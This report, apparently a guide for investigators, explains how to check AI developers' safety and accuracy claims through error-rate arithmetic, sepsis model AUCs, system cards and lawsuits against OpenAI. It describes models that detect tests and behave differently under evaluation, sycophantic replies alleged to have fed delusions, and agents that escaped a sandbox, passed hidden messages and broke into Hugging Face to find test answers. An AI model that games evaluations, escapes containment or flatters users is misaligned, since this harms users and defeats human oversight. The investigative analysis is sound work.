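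That last omission is probably the most serious for an investigator, and a developer could often fix it without revealing anything dangerous. The same omission made it hard to check OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

Incomplete reporting is common beyond weapons tests. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, a running collection of published test results, shows that 78% of the results lack at least one detail of the setup, so outsiders cannot re-run the tests. The details most often missing are the length limit on the model's answers and the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word.

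When details are too dangerous to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement about them. They concede that even a very detailed card may not let outsiders repeat every test, because the developer may have used a private version of the model or private test questions. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could earn full marks for describing a poor test well.

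### The cost of proving a very low error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, makes software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. Statements that such software makes up are called hallucinations. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same number. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company. His office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

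Pieces denied wrongdoing and told The HIPAA Journal that it believed it had stated its rate accurately. The settlement did not establish the true rate, but simple arithmetic shows what evidence would be needed to support the advertised one.

Suppose an auditor picks *n* summaries at random, checks each against the patient's record and finds no severe error. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of such a clean sample would be 0.99999<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the auditor needs a sample so large that this chance falls to 5%:

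0.99999<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 300,000

If the auditor finds one severe error, the required sample grows to about 474,000. A clinician who spent five minutes on each summary would need 25,000 hours to check 300,000 of them, which is more than 12 years of full-time work.

Disproving the claim takes much less work. The same clinician could check 1,000 summaries in about two weeks. If the advertised rate were true, the chance of finding at least one severe error would be about 1%, and the chance of finding two or more would be about 1 in 20,000. One severe error would be strong evidence against the claim, and two would be close to conclusive. Finding none would show very little, because a clean sample of 1,000 is compatible with a true rate of 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the advertised rate.

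An investigator can often start with the simpler question of how many outputs the company checked. According to Fierce Healthcare, Pieces had announced that its software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had plenty of material for a proper test. At the advertised rate, fewer than 54 in 5.4 million summaries would contain a severe error. A company that had checked only a few thousand could not have known that its error rate was that low.

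Reviewing 1,000 summaries tests the claim only if the summaries are a random sample. If they came from patients who had complained, errors among them would be little evidence of the overall rate. The reviewers also have to be very reliable. A reviewer who wrongly finds a severe error in one of every 1,000 sound summaries will, more often than not, reject a true claim when checking a sample of this size. A second clinician should therefore confirm each severe error before anyone publishes it.

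Investigators can test a claimed rate of severe errors only if the company defines "severe." Most people would count an invented allergy to penicillin, but they might disagree about a wrong date for an old operation. The company also has to say whether it counts errors before or after hospital staff correct them, and whether the rate is per summary or per sentence. If the rate is per sentence and a typical summary has 20 sentences, a rate of 1 in 100,000 allows a severe error in one of every 5,000 summaries.

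Abridge, which makes software that drafts notes from doctor-patient conversations, has published more useful definitions. Its staff grade each doubtful statement on two scales. One shows whether the transcript supports the statement, ranging from direct support to contradiction, and the other rates the severity of errors as minimal, moderate or major. An outsider can apply those scales to a sample of notes and dispute particular cases with the company.

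If Pieces advertises any such measure, the Texas settlement requires it to explain what the measure means and how it calculated the figure. Anyone who doubts an advertised error rate should therefore at least be able to find out what it counts. Pieces must also tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations and risks. The agreement runs for five years, but the company can ask the Attorney General to end it after one.

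### Workado and the students' test results

In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, disproved a company's claim without needing a test of its own. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. People use such tools to decide whether a student has cheated or a journalist has submitted machine-written copy, so mistakes can be serious.

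According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company took the model in its detector from a public website and never tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and posted their test results online. Workado advertised the result for academic text but sold the tool mainly to people who write marketing copy.

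| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy that Workado advertised | 98.3% |
| Students' best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text that was not academic | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model detected | 53.2% |

The last two figures measure different things, and the FTC itself confused them. When it announced the case, the FTC put the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content at "just 53 percent", and an official said the product did no better than a coin toss. But 53.2% is the share of AI-written text that the model caught. A coin toss would also have wrongly flagged about half of the human-written text. If both figures come from the same test, the model must have classified at least 74.5% of the human-written text correctly to reach an overall accuracy of 74.5%. Neither figure supports Workado's claim, but a campaign group that cited 53% as the overall accuracy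 would be making an error that the company could easily point out.

Model documentation worked about as well here as it can. The students reported separate results for academic and other text, much as Mitchell and Gebru had proposed for model cards, and anyone who read them could see that Workado's advertised figure did not fit its product. But the students had no stake in Workado's sales, and a company that documents its own model has less reason to publish results that undermine its advertising.

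The law also let the FTC win by showing that Workado lacked good evidence when it made the claim, even if nobody knew the true accuracy. That rule suits claims of very low error rates, because the company that chose to advertise the number has to pay for checking 300,000 outputs.

The final order, which the FTC approved in August 2025, bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it already has competent and reliable evidence, and requires it to keep that evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) adds that Workado must post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim. Each violation of the order can cost the company up to $53,088.

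### Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Hospitals have more experience than most buyers in checking vendors' claims. Epic, whose software holds patients' records at many American hospitals, sells a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers judge such models partly by their AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

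Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in several outside studies ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that relied on Epic's figures might therefore have overestimated the model's performance slightly, badly or not at all, and it could find out only by testing the model on its own patients.

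Some of the variation comes from how researchers test the model. The model keeps updating each patient's score, and many researchers evaluate it using the highest score a patient receives. That can count a warning as a success even if it came too late to help. The result also depends on which of several medical definitions of sepsis the researchers use.

Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that this version works differently from the first and that each hospital trains it on local data. Studies of the first version therefore don't refute claims about the second, and one hospital's result may not hold at another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and reports better AUCs, ranging from 0.82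 to 0.92. But it finds wide variation between institutions, a heavy alert load, and a low chance that any given alert is right.

A sepsis model with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alerts, because sepsis is uncommon. If 40 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, a model with an AUC of about 0.9 might flag 32 of them and wrongly flag 144 of the other 960. More than four in five alerts would then be false. An investigator looking into missed or ignored alerts should ask the hospital for the number of alerts staff received and the number that were correct, as well as the AUC in the vendor's brochure.

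### The rule on "source attributes"

A federal rule gave hospitals some of the information they needed for such checks. Since January 2025, developers of certified health-record software have had to provide 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they offer. These include the tool's developer, funding source, intended patients, training data, validation process, performance and known risks. This was the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified records, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). Users of the software could see the attributes, but the developer did not have to publish them.

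The Department of Health and Human Services proposed repealing the requirement in December 2025 and published the final rule on 28 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December. The rule also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to these tools.

In its proposal, the department argued that most clinicians lack the time or technical background to use the information. It wrote that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at one attribute. It also expected the repeal to encourage innovation by reducing the burden on developers.

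The California Department of Justice (2026) opposed the repeal. In an inquiry that began in 2022, it had asked hospitals how they dealt with racial bias in such tools. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They also said that vendors treated important details as proprietary. The department also cited a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in which about 90% of respondents rated transparency as important.

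That evidence shows that hospitals wanted the information, but not that anyone used it. The department's argument has a bigger flaw, though. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) points out that the main readers are the people who decide whether to buy a tool and those who later check whether it does what the vendor promised, rather than a clinician on a night shift. These readers need to know how the vendor tested the tool, and from 28 December they will have that information only if their contract requires it. A hospital that may need to investigate one of these tools should save the current attributes before then.

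Investigators can also test a tool without access to the model by examining records of how people respond to it. Nonalgorithmic describes records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained by suing. They concern a pilot in which Medicare, the US health programme for older people, uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved more than half the requests that the software had not. This gap does not prove that the software made mistakes, because it may have been passing doubtful cases to clinicians by design. But investigators can use ordinary records like these to find a specific discrepancy to ask about.

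### Who can test frontier models

Anyone with an account can question a public chatbot, so a newspaper can easily check whether it gives the kind of answer its developer says it refuses to give. Tests for dangerous abilities are harder because they require specialists and much more computing power, and testers may need a version of the model without its usual safeguards.

Governments have set up specialist bodies for this work. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models, largely under voluntary agreements with developers. The EU's AI Office can require access to a model to evaluate it. Such expertise is scarcer elsewhere in government. *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, quotes an assessment that many agencies lack both the technical ability to audit AI systems and the authority to demand the records.

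Independent evaluators do some of this testing. METR, a nonprofit, tests how well models can work on their own. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. METR did some of its evaluations in partnership with the developers, partly to test how such partnerships might work. It has also begun reviewing developers' own risk assessments, which is closer to what an investigator does with a safety report.

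Partnering with a developer gives evaluators access they could not get otherwise, but the developer can decide whom to invite and what to share. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends legal safe harbours to protect uninvited outside researchers who test models in good faith. The report, which the Governor of California commissioned before the state passed SB 53, summarises its own approach as "trust but verify". Other proposals go further and would make outside audits compulsory.

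### How a harder test changed the result for o3

An outside test of OpenAI's o3 shows how a system card can contain a correct number and still mislead. The April 2025 card included results from the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The test comes from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. On OpenAI's version, o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this sort of work.

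OpenAI had used multiple-choice questions with one correct answer each. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which a model must identify every correct statement in a list. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35% when SecureBio tested them this way. OpenAI's format may have been too easy to reveal the difference between the models.

SecureBio did not show that OpenAI had misreported anything. OpenAI disclosed which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the card came out, so OpenAI could not have followed it. OpenAI's early copy of the test also had slightly different questions. Still, the natural inference from the card, that the new model had made no progress in a dangerous field, did not hold. An investigator who finds "no improvement" in a card should ask whether the test was hard enough to show any.

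Outsiders can sometimes add missing context to a developer's results without running any tests. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models, so readers could see that scores had risen but not whether they were high. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. However, Gemini took the virology test in an easier format than the experts did, which biases that comparison in its favor.

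### Testing the wrong model

A developer may change a model after testing it, and a small change in training or safeguards can alter how it behaves. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) treats whether the tested and released versions match as something for readers to check. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it records that Anthropic ran its final safety tests on the same version it released. If a model card omits this information, the investigator should ask the developer for the identifier and date of each version.

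Safeguards can make a mismatch harder to spot. If a developer tests a model only with its safeguards on, the model may look harmless because it refuses to answer. McCaslin and colleagues note that such a model could be more dangerous after release if users get around the safeguards. A card should therefore give results with and without them.

A developer can also test several versions and publish the best result. McCaslin and colleagues mention companies that tried multiple variants to score well on particular tests of general ability, and they worry that the same could happen with safety tests. Repeating the test on the released model would probably reveal this, and that is another reason for a card to name the version precisely.

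### Too little access

Outside testers who can only send prompts and read the answers have trouble telling why a model does badly. The model may lack the ability, it may have refused, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Testers with only a few days before a launch have little chance to find out which.

Shallow access is therefore good for disproving a claim that a model can't do something, but poor for confirming it. If a developer writes that a model can't carry out a certain attack, one successful attempt in a controlled test refutes the claim. A hundred failed attempts show only that these testers, with these tools, did not succeed. The Pieces arithmetic works the same way, except that here nobody can calculate how many failures would be enough to confirm the claim.

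Outside evaluators should report what access they had, and a developer that cites them in a system card should include that information. "An independent organisation tested the model" may mean that specialists spent weeks with a version that had no safeguards, or that they had a few days with the ordinary product. SB 53 requires large developers to report the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, so an investigator has legal grounds to complain if the card gives only the evaluator's name.

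### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and made the engine run more cleanly during them. An AI model may do something similar without anyone having planned it. If test questions look different from ordinary requests, the model may behave better on the test questions, in which case a good score will not predict how it behaves for customers.

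In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUC of 0.83, well above chance but below the 0.92 that people achieved. A model that can spot a test may not behave differently in one. But later in 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes said it was probably being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, misbehaviour rose in some of their tests.

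Such findings weaken claims about a model's conduct more than claims about its knowledge. If a model can troubleshoot a virology experiment in a test, it has that knowledge whether or not it recognises the test. But a claim that a model never deceives users, or never attacks outside systems, depends on the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it.

Repeating the same test won't solve this, because the model may recognise it again. Investigators can ask the developer how often the model mentioned being tested, and whether it behaved differently when it did. Evaluators can build tests from real past tasks, which are harder to tell from ordinary work. They can also look at what models did outside tests. METR recommends analysing incidents inside the developer's own company, and asking whether training may have suppressed the evidence of worse problems. An outsider would usually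 need help from the developer or an official to see those incident records.

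## Connecting a record about a model to a harm

A system card can be fully accurate without showing how a particular person came to harm. Developers test a model before release and report how it behaves on average. Harm usually comes later, when an individual uses a specific product, and by then the developer may have updated the model or added features around it.

Michael Lines, a Californian with bipolar disorder, is suing OpenAI over his suicide attempt in March 2025. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, he alleges that ChatGPT affirmed his belief that he was Jesus Christ and, on the day of the attempt, encouraged him to go ahead. In 2023, his early questions were about topics such as meals and weightlifting. In May 2024, OpenAI made a new model, GPT-4o, his default. That September it added a memory feature that let ChatGPT use details from earlier conversations,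 and it updated the model in November and January. By March, Lines was using a later version of GPT-4o, and he alleges that ChatGPT had stored details of his diagnosis and medication. Tests run before GPT-4o's launch could not have covered the later version used together with those stored details.

Averages also hide what happens to the heaviest users. Suppose a developer reports that its model gave an unsafe reply to 2 in every 1,000 test messages about self-harm. If each reply were independent of the others, someone who sent 1,000 such messages would very probably get at least one unsafe reply:

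1 − 0.998<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 86%

Replies in a real conversation aren't independent, because the model builds on what came before. Lines quotes OpenAI's August 2025 acknowledgement that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges", so the risk in a long conversation could be higher still. Even if a court knew the correct rate of unsafe replies, it could not tell from that rate whether one of them led to an injury.

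### Evidence beyond the model's documentation

To reconstruct what happened to one person, an investigator needs records of the conversations, the product and the person's life. Several parties hold them.

| Evidence | What it can add | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation logs | What the user and the model wrote, and when | The user or family, through the account; the firm running the product |
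| Version history | Which model and update produced a reply | The developer; public release notes give part of it |
| Deployment settings | Whether memory, age checks and filters were on, and what standing instructions the model had | The firm running the product; users can see some of their own settings |
| Complaints and automated safety alerts | Whether the firm had warning about this user or similar ones | The firm; regulators and consumer groups for complaints sent to them |
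| Incident reports | The developer's account of what went wrong and what it changed | The developer; the AI Office or California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Medical and police records, and witnesses | The person's condition before and after, and other possible causes | Doctors, police, friends and family |

A case often starts with logs. Florida prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025, according to the office of the Florida Attorney General. But a log may not show which update produced a reply. A family should export the account's history early and ask the company in writing to preserve its own copy, along with the model version and settings for each relevant date. If another firm built the product on OpenAI's model, that firm may hold logs and settings that OpenAI does not.

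### Knowledge, misdescription and causation

A claimant or an authority may have to show one or more of three things: that the firm knew or should have known of the risk (knowledge), that it misled people about the product (misdescription), and that its model caused the injury (causation).

Model documentation is good evidence of knowledge because the developer wrote and dated it. A company that warned of a danger in 2023 can hardly claim to have first learned of it in 2025. But a general warning does not show that the company knew about a particular user. OpenAI relies on this difference in a suit over the Florida State University shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped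 him. To answer that, the claimant needs logs and any safety alerts on the gunman's account, because a system card would not show what OpenAI knew about him.

To show misdescription, an investigator compares what the firm told customers in its advertising with what it knew, which its documentation often records.

Showing that a model caused a harm requires comparing what the person did with what they would have done if the model had behaved differently. Investigators can't learn the latter from a document written before the person opened the app.

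How much this connection matters depends on the legal claim. Florida is suing OpenAI partly under a consumer-protection law that covers statements likely to mislead reasonable consumers to their detriment. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and the state could probably win them without tracing a particular death to ChatGPT. Florida also seeks damages for negligence and defective design, which require it to prove causation. A family suing over one person's injury usually has to prove causation too.

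### What claimants cite against OpenAI

Users and families have sued over several kinds of injury. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a family alleges that a user named Alice took her own life after GPT-4o fostered her emotional dependence. In Tech Justice Law's *A.Brooks AMENDED OpenAI Complaint* (2025), Allan Brooks alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions, and that OpenAI cut safety testing short and gave consumers no warning. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT diagnosed a man with a nervous-system disorder, wrote him a recovery plan and convinced him that he didn't need a doctor. Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in October 2026.

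State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and at least eight other states followed in October, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes a similar lawsuit, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's November lawsuit also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims.

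In Hawaii's best-known case, Tamlyn Hunt, a private resident and scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, sued in 2025 to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company adopted safety measures it had itself endorsed. Hunt explains the case in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

The table lists the main OpenAI documents and statements that Florida, Lines and Hunt rely on. The entries for Florida come from *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (Florida Attorney General, 2026).

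| OpenAI's document or statement | Cited by | Point it supports |
|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023 | Florida | Knowledge: the model might give advice on committing crimes |
| Preparedness Framework | Florida | Inadequate testing: OpenAI rushed GPT-4o despite its own procedures |
| Post on GPT-4o's sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), April 2025 | Florida, Lines | Knowledge: the model was "overly supportive but disingenuous" |
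| Post on users in crisis, August 2025 | Lines | Knowledge: safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Also that OpenAI could detect users at risk |
| Model release notes | Lines | Design: updates made replies more natural and more tailored to the user |
| Web page on safety and alignment | Florida, Lines | Misdescription: OpenAI presents safety as central to its work |
| Social media post that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Florida | Misdescription |
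| Post on sensitive conversations, October 2025 | Lines | Feasibility: OpenAI could have made the model respond more safely |
| Pledge of 20% of computing power to safety research, and *Planning for AGI and Beyond* | Hunt | OpenAI abandoned measures it had endorsed |

Florida cites no system card. Its best documentary evidence of what OpenAI knew is the technical report on GPT-4, which came before GPT-4o, the model Florida blames for several deaths. The difference in models weakens the evidence only slightly, because a company that knows its models may advise on crimes has reason to check the next one. The report is most useful when compared with OpenAI's marketing, because a parent who saw the post about teenagers' safety had no reason to look for a warning in a technical paper.

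The state also missed a more relevant document, the GPT-4o system card that OpenAI published in August 2024. In it, OpenAI warned that users might become emotionally reliant on the model, and that the model's ability to remember details about them could encourage dependence. Florida accuses OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to create this kind of reliance. The card would help show that OpenAI had identified the risk, though OpenAI could reply that it had disclosed it.

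Dates weaken some of the other evidence. The sycophancy post concerned an update that OpenAI released in late April 2025 and then withdrew. Lines attempted suicide about a month before that update, so the post is not an admission about the version he used. His lawyers can argue that earlier versions had the same fault in a milder form, but they would need OpenAI's version history and test results to prove it. The post on users in crisis came five months after his attempt (two of the complaint's footnotes wrongly date it to 2026), and it shows what OpenAI knew by August. His lawyers can use it mainly to ask when the company first noticed that long conversations weakened its safeguards.

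OpenAI's public replies mostly describe its current protections. In the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, the company said that minors need significant protection and that it had built safety for them into its products. This doesn't explain what OpenAI knew when it released GPT-4o, but it may matter more to the remedy. An Associated Press report in Fortune noted that all the October allegations might predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. If so, damages would depend on the older product, while a court asked to order changes would want to know whether the new version is safe. The watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of the new version's protections did not work as intended.

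### Why causation is harder to show

Florida and Lines both allege that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing to about a week to launch before Google's competing model. Lines says GPT-4 was tested for more than six months, and cites a tester who told reporters that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. If that account is right, it is strong evidence of carelessness.

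To connect the record to an injury, a claimant would still have to show that longer testing would have revealed the fault, that OpenAI would then have fixed it, and that the fix would have prevented the harm. The first step is doubtful for the tests Florida emphasises, because OpenAI's preparedness team looks for catastrophic risks. Even thorough testing for weapons expertise might not have revealed how the model would respond to a lonely or delusional person over several weeks.

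Conversation logs show what a chatbot told the injured person, which a system card cannot. According to Florida's complaint, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler examined Brooks's logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. To judge whether those rates were unusual, an expert would need to measure ordinary users' conversations in the same way. Even extreme rates would not show how Brooks would have fared with a less agreeable chatbot.

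In Lines's case, evidence that OpenAI should have known of the danger can also weaken the argument that ChatGPT caused the harm. His lawyers cite research that religious delusions occur in about 15% to 33% of manic episodes to argue that OpenAI should have recognised the danger to people with bipolar disorder. OpenAI could use the same research to argue that Lines might have had the delusion without ChatGPT. He had also been in a manic episode on a flight in February, some weeks before the ChatGPT replies that feature most heavily in his complaint. His lawyers don't have to prove that ChatGPT was the only cause, but they do need medical evidence that it made the episode worse or the attempt more likely.

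They have an unusually good comparison between two replies ChatGPT gave to the same man. In March 2025, it answered Lines as if it were God. In October, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT handled distress, and when Lines asked on 30 October to speak with God, ChatGPT told him that it could not impersonate a divine being. The contrast suggests that a safer response was technically possible, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI knew how to produce one in March or that Lines would have stopped if ChatGPT had refused.

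Causation may be easier to prove when somebody follows specific advice. Florida describes the case of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him that he could safely combine two substances. A toxicologist can say whether the combination killed him, and investigators can read in the log what he asked beforehand. The remaining dispute would be whether he relied on the answer or would have taken the substances anyway. A suicide or a shooting has far more possible explanations, including the person's own decision.

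### What courts have ruled

Hunt sued OpenAI over its safety promises but had no specific injury. OpenAI argued that nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). Hunt replied by claiming a personal stake based on expertise in AI safety.

The judge dismissed the complaint in September 2025 because Hunt lacked standing, the right to bring a case, which requires that the claimant suffered a concrete injury. The order, U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), does not hold that OpenAI kept its promises or that its products were safe. The judge allowed Hunt to amend four of the five claims. Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025) reports that in October, after Hunt had filed a new complaint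 and asked for an order blocking the technology, the judge told OpenAI to respond. Hunt had no lawyer, so a better-prepared case might go further, but a claimant relying on broken promises alone would still have to show a concrete injury.

Families don't have this problem, because they can point to a death or an illness. State attorneys general can often act for the public without an injured claimant. Florida asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as undecided. No ruling on whether ChatGPT caused a user's injury had been reported by early December.

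### Harms that the required records leave out

The harms in most of these suits fall outside SB 53, which concerns only catastrophic risk. A developer could comply fully without writing anything about emotional dependence, discrimination or lost jobs.

Florida had to rely on outside research for evidence of dependence. It cites an MIT Media Lab study in which people who spent more time each day with ChatGPT over four weeks were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. That is a reason for concern, but lonely people may also choose to use a chatbot more. A Drexel University study of teenagers' online posts found all six signs of behavioural addiction, but those teenagers had chosen to write about their attachment to AI companions, and the study was not limited to ChatGPT. OpenAI could investigate dependence much better because it can see whether people's use changed after an update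 or after it turned on memory, but SB 53 does not require it to publish such an analysis.

In discrimination cases, even a good record may show that a group was harmed without showing which of its members were. If a hiring tool selects 40 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 equally qualified Black applicants, it rejects 70 Black applicants instead of the 60 it would have rejected at the white applicants' rate. The disparity accounts for ten of those 70 rejections, or one in seven. That figure alone falls well short of showing that bias was more likely than not the reason a particular applicant was rejected. American employment law does allow some claims based on a tool's effect on a group, and a bias audit is much stronger evidence for those. A system card for the general-purpose model inside the tool would be weaker evidence, because the employer's instructions and cut-off score could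 change the result.

Effects on jobs are even harder to trace. Hunt warned that AI could disrupt a substantial share of Hawaii's professional jobs within five to seven years, and that an isolated economy would struggle to adapt. A developer may well publish tests showing that its model can do office work, but it does so to attract customers. If an employer then cuts staff, the evidence of its reasons will be in the employer's budgets and emails, and a recession or a lost contract may also have contributed.

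The EU's rules cover more kinds of harm, including harmful manipulation and serious effects on public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The AI Office could therefore ask whether a model encourages dependence or discriminates on a large scale, while SB 53 gives California no equivalent basis for asking. But the Act focuses on harm that can spread widely, so a safety report may discuss mental health in general without mentioning the kind of conversation that Lines had.

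### Incident reports as evidence

An incident report can connect a model to a harm more directly than a system card can, because it is written after the event. In California, a developer reports the date, a short description, why the event qualifies as a reportable incident and whether it involved internal use. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice report the chain of events, the harm and the model involved. They also analyse the cause, including the outputs that contributed and any safeguards that failed. Those last details would be more useful for proving causation than anything in a system card.

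The EU also covers more events than California. Its definition of a serious incident includes incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a person's death or serious harm to someone's health, so a single suicide could qualify, though it would not normally be a critical safety incident in California.

A collection of reports could reveal a pattern that a single case cannot. If reports of delusions rose after an update and fell when the developer withdrew it, the update would be a plausible cause. Investigators would need the number of users in each period to calculate the rate of reports, and would have to allow for news coverage, which can prompt people to report older cases. Such a pattern could strengthen an individual claim, but the claimant would still need to show that the update affected them.

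The main weakness is that the firm involved decides whether an event qualifies and writes the first explanation. The firm may not know about the harm, because when a user is hospitalised it may see only that their messages have stopped. If it does know, its lawyers have reason to emphasise the user's illness or misuse and say little about design. In October 2026 OpenAI said that it was reviewing misaligned models and had found nothing close to July's intrusion into another AI company. Outsiders can't assess that statement without knowing which records OpenAI searched and what it counted as close.

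Investigators can check a firm's account against records written by others, such as hospital notes, police files and complaints to consumer agencies. They should also ask for the original records behind the firm's account. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced a stalker's delusions and helped him produce long, official-looking documents about her. OpenAI said it had suspended the relevant accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. But she alleges that the company's automated safety system had detected warning signs by August 2025. If so, OpenAI should have a dated alert and a record of what its staff did next. Her lawyers will want both, because a report written after the lawsuit could describe the suspensions and omit the earlier warning.

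## One investigation followed through: California and OpenAI in 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Four months later, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office had to decide whether to investigate, demand unpublished records and compare them with the company's public promises. Most of the public evidence comes from documents that no AI law required OpenAI to write.

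### What OpenAI had published before the attack

OpenAI had said publicly how it would handle models with advanced hacking skills. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags ‘High’ Cyber Risk as State AGs Warn Industry*, the company said it relied on hardened infrastructure, "egress monitoring" (watching the traffic that leaves a network) and "continuous system oversight". The last phrase could mean that OpenAI watched every internal test, or only the products its customers use.

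OpenAI's system card covered only one of the two models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other, an unreleased model OpenAI calls Internal Model 1, did most of the damage. SB 53 did not require a public report on that model because OpenAI never planned to release it. Any summary of the risks from using it internally would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence.

The public had one clue. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI later said it had reported "early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways" in the GPT-5.6 system card, among other places. Someone who noticed the passage could have asked which outside sites the agents had reached and what OpenAI had done about it.

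### The attack and the missed warnings

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. Staff were testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and had left off some of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. Those that got stuck on these tasks found a way onto the internet, left messages for one another in a shared internal service, and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers, but none of this improved their scores.

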